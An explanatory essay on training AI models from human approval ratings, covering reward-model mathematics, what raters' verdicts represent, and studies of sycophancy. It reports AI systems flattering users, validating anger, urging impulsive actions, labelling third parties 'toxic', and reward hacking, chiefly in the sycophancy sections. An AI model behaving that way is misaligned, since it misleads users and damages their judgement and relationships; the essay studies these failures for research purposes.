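# Training AI values on human approval ratings: enlightened values or majority bias?

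## How human approval becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of their output. A language model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude first learns to predict text by training on an enormous body of writing, a stage called pretraining. A model trained only to predict text will continue an insult or a false rumour as fluently as a recipe. Developers therefore show people samples of the model's output, record which ones those people approve of, and adjust the model to produce more of that kind.

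The raters who give these verdicts are either paid annotators or ordinary users who click a thumbs-up. The developer combines their verdicts into one score and trains the model to score highly. But raters disagree, most of all on moral and political questions, and a single score can rank two outputs in only one way, so it is unclear whose values, if anyone's, a high-scoring model has learned.

### From a verdict to a score

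The method predates today's chatbots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents by showing people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asking which was better. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the idea to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, and named the result InstructGPT. Their procedure is worth following in detail because they documented it unusually fully.

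First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. This gave a starting model that could already behave roughly like an assistant.

The model then produced between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a contractor ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36. When evaluating finished models, the contractors also rated each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7 and flagged particular faults, such as invented facts or denigration of a protected group.

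Rankings, marks out of seven and thumbs up or down are all approval ratings, but they require different judgments from raters. A thumb takes one click and no comparison with an alternative. A mark out of seven requires each rater to decide what a five means. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people found them easier to give than numerical scores in some domains, and the comparisons were equally useful for learning. Their raters could also call two clips equally good or say they couldn't compare them. The experimenters left the incomparable pairs out of the data, so a rater who thinks the choice makes no sense has no effect on the score.

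From the pairwise choices the developer fits a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, r. The usual bridge between choices and numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The reward model's scores work like Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points gives an estimate of who will win. Suppose that 60 raters in 100 prefer answer A to answer B. The scores match that split when the gap r(A) − r(B) equals ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. An even split gives a gap of zero, and a 90 to 10 split gives a gap of 2.20. Because the predictions depend only on gaps, adding five points to every answer's score would change none of them. Ouyang and colleagues therefore set the zero point at the average score of the contractors' own written answers.

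The formula gives 0.41 both when 60 people firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B, and when 100 people each waver and pick A six times in ten. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), points out that the standard approach assumes the second case, treating conflicting choices as noisy readings of one shared truth. When people actually hold different values, fitting the reward model amounts to settling a dispute among them.

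In practice, developers don't collect 100 votes on each pair of responses. Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor label most comparisons to save money. The reward model therefore has to estimate the split indirectly, by fitting one function to choices that different people made on about 33,000 different prompts. The fit is rough, and in one experiment reward models predicted the choices of the raters who trained them 72.4% of the time, about as often as two of the project's raters agreed with each other (72.6%).

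The last step needs no raters. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. But the reward model is reliable only for answers that resemble the ones people rated. If training optimizes too hard for its score, the language model ends up producing text that the reward model scores too highly. Developers guard against this with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence penalty, which lowers an answer's score as the tuned model's probabilities move away from those of the starting model.

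The penalty's weight is a technical setting with large effects on contested questions. Halpern and colleagues give the exact solution for an idealised case, which can be applied to the 60 to 40 example. If the starting model gives answers A and B equally often, then with a penalty weight of 1 the tuned model picks A 60% of the time, which happens to match the raters. With a weight of one fifth it picks A 88% of the time, and with a weight of one tenth, 98%. A low weight can therefore turn a modest lead among raters into near-unanimity in the model. A heavier penalty makes the tuned model keep more of the habits of its pretraining text, which no rater approved.

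Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, the best-known alternative, tunes the language model directly on raters' comparisons. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Steve Coyne (2026) argues that nearly all the questions about what raters contribute apply unchanged to this method.

### Why developers turned to approval

The practical case for training on human approval is strong, starting with the fact that people can often recognise good conduct that they could neither demonstrate nor define. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback, although it was unclear how anyone would write a formula that rewards a backflip. People can likewise recognise tact or fairness in an answer to a grieving user without being able to define it, and more is at stake there. Halpern and colleagues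 attribute the difficulty to tacit knowledge and subtle trade-offs, which people apply readily but can hardly state in formal terms.

Training on approval also takes little human time or computing. In the 2017 experiments, raters needed three to five seconds for a typical comparison, and they judged less than 1% of what the systems did, because the reward model estimated the reward for the rest. The reinforcement learning stage for the largest version of InstructGPT used less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3.

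Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. It would be circular to judge the training by that result alone, since it also measures approval, but other results showed improvement too. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, it invented material 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Raters who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original contractors did. However, Ouyang and colleagues found no significant improvement on two tests of social bias, and because the model had become better at doing what people asked, it produced more toxic text than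 GPT-3 when they instructed it to be as biased as possible.

A further attraction of RLHF is that a company can collect comparisons without first settling on a code of ethics, which even philosophers have not agreed on. The company still has to make some ethical decisions. The contractors worked from detailed written instructions, and the researchers answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues also had to decide what raters should prioritize when a user asked for something harmful. They chose helpfulness to the user during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. RLHF let the developers make these decisions piecemeal, in a labelling guide, without defending a general theory.

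### What part ratings play now

Since InstructGPT, developers have added three other sources of reward to human ratings. When a computer can check the result, as with a sum or a piece of code, the check can serve as the reward. In AI feedback, a model judges outputs in place of a human rater, often against written principles. A rubric is a list of separate, weighted criteria that an AI judge marks as met or unmet.

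According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), rubrics and human preferences are the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), a paper on automated essay feedback, rejects a simple right-or-wrong check as too coarse for judging feedback. It also rejects human preferences as highly subjective and open to reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the job well. Rubrics and preferences can be combined. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a model learns to write rubrics and is rewarded when its rubric ranks the report people preferred above the one they rejected. Human approval then reaches the report-writing model only indirectly, through the rubric.

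OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the questions behind its reward signals: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written principles, and whether users like them. The company wrote the post after an April 2025 update made its GPT-4o model noticeably more sycophantic, or prone to flatter and agree with users. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs up and down, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal. User approval was therefore one of several signals, and its relative weight mattered a great deal, though OpenAI did not publish the weights.

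OpenAI publishes its written principles for model behaviour in a document called the Model Spec. Its post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company starts from these principles and uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach models how to apply them. The *Model Spec* (2025) says that the models in use do not yet fully reflect it, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that no single method teaches all the behaviour the Spec describes.

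Anthropic, the developer of Claude, likewise trains towards a written document, which it calls a constitution, and it too still uses human raters. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic states that crowd workers help to improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" as part of the training text, but this phrase does not specify how many of the preferences came from people and how many from other models.

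OpenAI has published less about GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers interactions with ChatGPT and Codex users who have not opted out, material from vendors and experienced professionals, and synthetic data. It has no entry for ratings. OpenAI's safety overview attributes part of Astra's improved alignment to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning", which could mean grading by people, by models or by both. The public record suggests that leading laboratories still use human ratings, but outsiders cannot tell how much of a current model's conduct comes from them.

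Writing down principles does not settle whose values a model should learn. OpenAI accepts that more capable models will not settle this by themselves, writing of ethics that "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make." Dozens of its employees have written parts of the Model Spec, with feedback from the public. As Halpern and colleagues observe, a constitution also combines people's views, this time about principles, and someone must still use discretion when two principles conflict.

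### What the score might stand for

On the most hopeful reading, the score approximates enlightened values, meaning what people would endorse if they were well informed, had reflected and had heard those affected. This reading has some support. Ouyang and colleagues screened their contractors for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups, and a person comparing two answers may notice a merit or a cruelty that would never come up in an opinion poll. But comparing answers falls far short of hearing the people they affect.

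The Bradley–Terry score can be read more simply as a measure of majority opinion. It rises with the share of raters who choose an answer, whatever their reasons, though it combines individual choices into a ranking less directly than a vote does.

The score may instead largely reflect the designers' views, rather than enlightened values or majority bias, because the researchers wrote the instructions and chose contractors partly for agreement with their own labels. Ouyang and colleagues said that their procedure aligned the model to a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". Coyne calls this use of raters "extension", meaning that they apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. He contrasts it with treating raters as evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks, and with giving them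 authority to decide on the public's behalf, which he argues would require a random or representative selection of people. The InstructGPT contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and the prompts came largely from customers whom OpenAI had admitted from a waitlist that began with its own employees.

Some of the score is noise. The InstructGPT raters agreed with each other on about 73% of pairs, while two people choosing at random would agree on half. In their reward model, Christiano and colleagues included a 10% chance that a rater answers at random.

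These readings can be tested because they make different predictions. If a score reflects enlightened values, it should hold up when raters get more information and more time. If it reflects the majority's views, it should change when the make-up of the rater pool changes, and if it reflects the designers' views, it should change when the instructions change. If noise dominates, the same rater will often reverse a verdict when shown the same pair again. One reading may not fit everything a model writes. Raters who catch an invented quotation in a summary are providing evidence about a fact, but when they choose between two answers on assisted dying, they may be expressing little more than their own opinion.

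## What a rater's approval stands for

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she was wrong to stop speaking to her brother, who never repaid money he borrowed from her and then missed their mother's birthday. Answer A is that she was right to protect herself and owes him nothing. Answer B is that her anger makes sense, but she could still ask him what happened. A rater picks one, and the choice becomes training data.

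The rater may simply like the chosen answer. For example, a rater in the woman's position might find A more comforting. Or the rater may judge the answer right because it gets the facts and the ethics correct. The rater may also choose by predicting what the public, or the employer who will check the work, would accept. Or the rater may endorse the answer on reflection, and would still choose it after hearing the brother's story and thinking the matter over. Philosophers dispute what such reflection requires, but this rough sense is enough to distinguish endorsing an answer from liking it.

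One person's verdicts can differ on all of these. The woman might enjoy A, suspect that B is right, expect her friends to prefer A, and wish a year later that she had followed B. Her thumbs-up would look the same whichever of these judgments it expressed. To interpret a rating, a developer has to know who gave it, what question they were answering and what they knew at the time.

### Three roles for raters

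Coyne asks what reason a developer has to act on a rater's verdict. He distinguishes three roles, extension, evidence and authority, and each requires different raters and a different way of handling disagreement.

Under extension, the correct verdict is the one the designers would have given. If a company has decided that its assistant should not take sides in a family dispute after hearing one party, then B is correct and a rater who picks A has made a mistake. The company should hire people who reproduce its judgement and test them against examples its staff have labelled. It can treat disagreement among raters as noise and overrule any of them. A model trained this way reflects human values only insofar as it reflects the designers' values.

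If approval is evidence, the rater knows something that the designers don't. When that is a fact, such as whether the woman could recover an unwritten loan in court, the developer should look for raters with expertise. If these raters disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and taking the majority verdict can be sensible. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if each rater is independently right 60% of the time, the majority verdict of three raters is right about 65% of the time, and that of 101 raters about 98%. The theorem doesn't apply if the raters share a blind spot, because their errors are then not independent. Coyne therefore gives weight to diversity among raters for judgements about harm. People who have fled an abusive relative or been cut off by a sibling may foresee harms in A or B that other raters would miss.

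Raters can also supply evidence about what their community thinks. For this purpose, a developer needs a pool of raters that resembles the community, or people who are unusually good at judging its opinions. If raters split 60 to 40 between A and B, a developer who records only that A won loses the information about how opinion is divided. Reflecting human values would then mean describing the community's opinions accurately, including any that are cruel or mistaken.

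If a rater's approval is treated as an exercise of authority, it counts because of who gives it, as a vote does. Coyne compares such raters to a "mini-legislature". No single rater has this authority, and even a representative group would probably have it only if the company agreed to be bound by the group's decisions. Such a body usually settles disagreement by majority rule, though Coyne notes that some philosophers doubt its fairness. A developer might give extra weight to minority groups. On this view, reflecting human values means that the public made the decision, whether or not it decided well.

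One objection is that raters can hardly have authority over the company that hires them and writes their questions. Coyne replies that governments create agencies that operate independently and even supervise the governments that created them. The comparison is limited because a statute often protects an independent agency, whereas a company can usually replace its raters when it dislikes the results.

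The wording of the question also pushes raters towards one role or another. Coyne's examples include "Which best fits company policy?", which uses raters as an extension of the company, and "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?", which uses them as a source of evidence about a community. Asking whether the system should be able to produce an output at all invites raters to exercise authority. Raters who are asked only which answer is better have to choose a role themselves.

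Coyne recommends different roles for different questions. He would leave tone largely to the designers, treat factual accuracy and offensiveness as matters of evidence, and give politically controversial questions to representative raters with authority. In the woman's case, the company can decide how warm the answer should be, and a lawyer can say whether the loan is recoverable. The question of whether she did wrong is harder to assign, because the choice of role depends on whether moral questions have answers that hold regardless of opinion. Raters can supply evidence about the answer if they do, but Coyne thinks only extension or authority will fit if they don't and reasonable people persistently disagree.

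Coyne therefore suggests rating each quality separately. That makes each rating easier to interpret, but someone must still decide how much warmth should count against candour when the ratings conflict. He acknowledges this but points out that any single score already contains such a weighting, usually unstated.

### How two developers used their raters

InstructGPT is Coyne's main example of extension. Ouyang and colleagues compared applicants' labels and rankings with their own and set a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. They also graded applicants' written answers to sensitive prompts. An applicant who consistently disagreed with the researchers about family disputes would have been less likely to get the job, however good their reasons.

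But the researchers also asked applicants how well they could identify sensitive speech concerning different groups. Coyne sees a conflict, because with this question the researchers were seeking knowledge they may lack, while applicants scored lower on the agreement test for disagreeing with the researchers. He accepts that the two aims are compatible when the designers themselves want to track some outside standard, but he does not think this explains the hiring for InstructGPT.

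Anthropic gave its crowdworkers more freedom when it trained a helpful and harmless assistant in 2022. Bai, Jones and colleagues wrote that they mostly "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". They chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, did not filter them by agreement, and banned only a few whose work was very poor. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Coyne classes this as evidence, though a chat channel where workers could discuss hard cases with the researchers made their judgements somewhat less independent.

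Letting raters interpret "helpful" for themselves causes a problem in the brother case. One worker may call A more helpful because it supports the woman, and another may call B more helpful because it might save a relationship. The developer then receives two "more helpful" labels that mean different things. Similar confusion can arise even when raters are supervised more closely. InstructGPT's raters had general instructions to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but the instructions didn't specify whether to apply company policy, their own conscience or community standards. Coyne suspects that such vagueness partly explains why raters often agree so little, but he offers no experiment to test this.

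Neither project gave its raters authority in Coyne's sense, because neither recruited a representative sample of the public and agreed to follow its decisions. He finds raters with that authority mainly in research proposals, such as jury learning, which lets developers specify whose verdicts should count.

Coyne warns that a developer may attribute its own choices to experts or the public, which he calls misattribution. Suppose an assistant urges thousands of users to break with their families, and its developer replies that people preferred this. If the developer chose those people because they agreed with its staff, wrote their instructions and discarded the dissenters, most of the responsibility still belongs to the developer. Coyne likens misattribution to "agency laundering", a term he takes from Rubel, Castro and Pham.

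In making this charge, Coyne warns about a temptation but does not document a company that set out to mislead anyone in this way. Ouyang and colleagues were open about whose preferences they had used. Coyne also recognises that open extension has the advantage of leaving the developer clearly accountable for what the model does.

### Liking an answer and endorsing it

Coyne's framework covers what developers should do with a verdict, but users who click a thumbs-up have usually received no instructions. OpenAI learned how misleading their approval can be when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. According to OpenAI, the new version went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". If asked about the brother, such a model would probably have given a more heated version of answer A.

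User approval influenced this episode twice, first as an added training signal and then in an A/B test before the launch, which suggested that the small number of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no deployment test for sycophancy and decided to launch based on the users' response. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version.

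OpenAI's account does not isolate the effect of the thumbs data. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresh information. The company described the user feedback as "likely amplifying" the shift and published no comparison with a version trained without it. It also defended the signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In its first post on the rollback, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That would bring ratings closer to what people endorse on reflection, although a person can stay satisfied for years with advice that kept them from learning the other side of a quarrel.

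In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In disputes from a Reddit forum where readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong, the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their conduct. One also varied the warmth of the reply, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of the affirming replies,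 in points on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, varied tone (804 people) | Imagined dispute, varied source (801 people) | Own dispute, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

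Participants gave higher marks to affirming replies, which left them less willing to apologise or make amends. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirming ones. Neither using a warmer tone nor labelling the advice as coming from an AI changed how the replies affected people's judgement of the dispute.

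These results show a preference for affirmation over criticism, but they are weaker evidence that people liked responses they would not endorse on reflection. Cheng and colleagues did not ask participants to reconsider their ratings later. The imagined disputes at least had an outside verdict, since the forum's readers had blamed the poster. The live conversations had no such check, and some participants may have been right about their own quarrels.

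The alternative was also harsh. In the live chat, the critical chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to a preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title. Few good advisers would start from that position. Answer B lies between affirmation and condemnation, and the experiments had no neutral condition to show how people rate such an answer.

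Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested a gentler form of disagreement. They told one version of a chatbot to be respectful but put accuracy before agreement, told a second to be mildly sycophantic and a third to be strongly sycophantic, and left a fourth at its default. When 200 people discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week, they rated the accuracy-first version below the default by 0.78 points on respect, 0.64 on satisfaction and 0.52 on trust, on five-point scales. In separate tests where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version finished with the right answer 82% of the time, against 60% for the default and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one.

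So the most reliable version received the worst ratings, though Naveed and Fain caution that people may have disliked its tone rather than its disagreement. Flattery also had limited appeal, since neither sycophantic version scored significantly better than the default. In a second study, 198 people used the chatbots for feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of the final drafts did not differ detectably between versions. Sycophancy may do more damage where users start with false beliefs. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on problem-solving tasks, and a less sycophantic chatbot moved more of their wrong beliefs to neutral or correct ones.

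The strongest evidence that users don't always reward flattery comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market or sharing a sum with a stranger. Participants stated which way they were leaning, then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one told to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. For the more sycophantic chatbot, the difference was 59 points. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable.

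The ordinary chatbot also did some good despite its bias. It narrowed the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, and it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that AI advice would push people further apart.

These findings are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues. Someone deciding how to invest wants to choose well and has little reason to mind correction, but someone asking whether they wronged a relative is also defending their view of themselves. The studies also made different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an already agreeable chatbot with a more flattering one, while Cheng's team compared affirmation with condemnation. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already validate users about as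 much as users want. If so, training on approval would tend to keep models near that level, which is still well above even-handedness, rather than make them ever more flattering.

Direct evidence of later regret is rare. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs, take over their moral judgements or lead them to act against their own values. The most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but rates were higher when users discussed relationships. In some conversations, Claude called a third party "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship. The woman with the estranged brother could easily receive such advice.

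In separate data from users who had submitted feedback, conversations flagged for moderate or severe risk received thumbs-up ratings more often than usual. Sharma and colleagues also found users who had sent messages drafted by Claude and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". They do not show that these same users had given a thumbs-up beforehand. The researchers also allow that the high ratings could reflect a settled wish to defer to an adviser, which some users might endorse after careful thought.

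Users disagree about the value of this support. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyzed users' discussions about ChatGPT and found serious concerns about sycophancy in about 9% of them. Some people worried that constant validation could make users feel justified in cutting off relationships. Others welcomed the validation and used the chatbot as an accessible source of therapeutic help.

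### Whether trained raters do better

A developer could reply that most of this evidence concerns the wrong people. A user in a quarrel wants comfort, while a paid rater with written instructions has no stake in the outcome and can assess the answer calmly. On this view, sycophancy comes from users' thumbs-up ratings, and properly supervised rating largely avoids it.

OpenAI's experience gives this reply some support. Its expert testers, who knew the company's written principles well, had doubts about a version of GPT-4o that ordinary users liked. But none of the testers explicitly flagged the model's fault, sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

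*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test on three datasets of human choices. Chatbot Arena records votes by users of a public website that compares AI models. HH-RLHF comes from a 2022 Anthropic project in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Community Alignment contains choices by raters in five countries and is meant to capture diverse values. The researchers used an AI grader to assess whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The grader matched the majority human label on 92% of the 299 examples they checked.

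The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | Chatbot Arena (users) | HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | Community Alignment (raters in five countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
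| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, the crowdworkers favoured agreement slightly more than the users did, which counts against the reply. But much of their preference was harmless, because it was often largest when the user was right. When the user's moral claim was invalid, the crowdworkers' preference for agreement almost vanished, while the users' grew. The woman's claim that she was right to cut off her brother is probably a contested one, and on contested claims the crowdworkers were only about five points better than the users.

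The comparison cannot isolate the effect of training or instructions, because the three collections contain different prompts and answers, and because the crowdworkers were playing the part of the user. None of the raters were hired and supervised as InstructGPT's were. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that a preference for agreement depends on who the raters are, which examples they see and what they are asked to do.

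The experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that people can favor affirming replies even when they have no personal stake. Participants who only imagined being in a dispute rated the affirming reply more highly, and by a larger margin than people who discussed their own conflicts. The forum's readers, who had seen the original disputes as outsiders, blamed the poster. A developer who tells raters to put themselves in the user's place may therefore bring back some of the bias that hiring outsiders could remove.

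Training can amplify even a small preference for agreement. In HH-RLHF, raters chose the more agreeable answer in about 59% of the comparisons where the two answers differed in agreeableness. Suppose a reward model learned exactly that preference, the answers differed in no other way, and the starting model gave each equally often. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, the tuned model would give the agreeable answer about 97% of the time. For Community Alignment, the same calculation turns a 52% share into 73%.

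Real answers differ in many other ways, and a reward model might learn to favour agreement only where it is warranted. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), formal work by Shapira and colleagues shows that training can make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on whether the answers it tended to give before training earn higher reward when they endorse the user's view. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites studies in which some types of sycophancy grew stronger after this kind of training.

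More specific questions could help raters. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people who rated chatbots directly for sycophancy separated the highly sycophantic ones from the others by 2.32 standard deviations, a very large difference. Yet participants in Cheng's experiments described affirming chatbots as "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did critical ones. People may be able to recognise flattery when asked to look for it and still reward it when asked only how good an answer was.

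Good criteria do not guarantee a good reward model. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model, also called a preference model, that had been explicitly trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On artificial prompts, it still sometimes scored the answer with more potential to undermine the user's own judgement higher.

Asking raters to mark down flattery also changes their role. The company has already decided that candour should outweigh comfort when a woman asks about her brother, and the raters apply that decision to new cases. In Coyne's terms this is extension, so the company cannot cite the resulting ratings as independent evidence that people prefer candour.

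## What a rating leaves out

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, and a mark from 1 to 7 carries less than three. Raters usually know much more than that about their own verdict, so even honest, careful ratings leave out most of what they know.

Suppose a man whose mother has terminal cancer asks a chatbot whether the law should let doctors help her die. One answer sets out the main arguments on each side and takes no position. The other supports a legal right to assisted dying for competent adults, with safeguards. A rater prefers the balanced answer. The developer has only the question, the two answers and the rater's choice.

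### Five kinds of lost information

A rating does not record why the rater gave it. A rater who rejects an answer supporting assisted dying may believe the practice is wrong, or she may support it but think a chatbot should not campaign for it. She may have noticed that the answer misdescribed the law, or simply found it too long. The developer needs to know which, because these reasons lead to different choices elsewhere. If a user asks for help writing a speech in favour of assisted dying, a rater who objects only to unprompted advocacy will want a good speech, and a rater who thinks the practice wrong may not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that a pairwise label does not determine how much the rater valued caution or concision. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) adds that raters cannot separate what they personally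 like from what they think is good for the public. Someone might want the option of an assisted death for herself and still fear what legalising it would do to others.

A rating also leaves out how strongly the rater prefers an answer. One rater may barely favour the balanced answer while another thinks the supportive one is dangerous, yet each contributes a single choice. The Bradley–Terry score doesn't recover the difference, because it depends on how often people choose an answer. A majority with a weak preference can therefore outvote a minority with a strong one.

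Preferences also come with conditions. The same rater might want the balanced answer by default and the supportive one when a user asks for the case in favour. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed 1,500 short texts in which people described how an AI should behave, and often found this distinction between default and requested behaviour. One person wrote that a model "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". A developer could test each condition with its own pair of answers, but would first have to guess which conditions matter to people.

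A forced choice doesn't record a rater's doubt. A rater who has never thought about assisted dying and one who has agonised over it for years both have to pick an option. Letting raters decline to choose doesn't help if the developer then discards the pairs they declined to judge, as Christiano and colleagues did.

Finally, the rater may have found both answers acceptable. No number of comparisons can show this, because Bradley–Terry scores are only relative and have no threshold for acceptability. A gap of one point could separate two excellent answers or two terrible ones.

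### Ratings with no settled opinion behind them

In the cases so far, the rater had a definite preference that the rating did not fully convey. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some raters have no definite preference. They think developers should check for this before debating how to combine ratings.

The argument starts from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on several political issues, people asked the same question months apart gave nearly random answers. Many had no opinion but answered anyway. Researchers call such an answer a non-attitude, and later work suggested that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

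Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from three other types of response. A constructed preference is a judgment someone forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind. A rater who has just read about a painful death may judge the answers on assisted dying differently from one who has just read about pressure on disabled patients. In a classic framing experiment, people chose differently when told that 90% of patients survive a treatment than when told that 10% die. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the rating process, such as a rater misreading the task. A genuine preference reflects the rater's real values or tastes, which may not be fully settled. It tends to stay the same over time and across different wordings, predict what the rater does, and fit their related views.

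The researchers would train on genuine preferences, exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, improve the questions that produce constructed preferences, and fix the process that produces artifacts.

They looked for these types in two datasets with individual people's ratings of similar items. In PRISM, people in 75 countries talked with AI models and scored the answers on a 100-point scale. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts, many chosen because they were borderline, from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm).

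Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find very similar items that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores. In PRISM, 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 36% of 673 were.

Both figures are less reliable than they look. An appendix to the paper gives a PRISM rate of 55%, based on about 44,000 pairs at the same similarity threshold, so the result depends heavily on which pairs are counted. The PluriHarms figure includes 392 pairs of ratings on prompts that the researchers judged to differ in harm, which a careful rater should score differently. Of the other 281 pairs, which were on prompts they judged equivalent, 71% had scores within 15 points of each other and 17% had scores more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request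 for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different words. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and there were only seven pairs of prompts in all.

PRISM allowed a stricter test because some people had scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 such cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points. In the most extreme example, a user wrote "Hello" and the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" One person scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

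The researchers sorted the 44 cases by hand into their four types.

| Content of the exchange | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artifact | Genuine but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual questions | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ethical or political questions | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
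| Total | 25 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

In a typical example of a constructed preference, a model declined to say whether Kanye West is a good role model. One person scored the answer 87 and later 54, and the researchers suggest that it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. A rater could easily waver in the same way over a chatbot that takes no position on assisted dying. In one of the measurement artifacts, the model only repeated the user's words, and the same person scored this failure 47 and 1.

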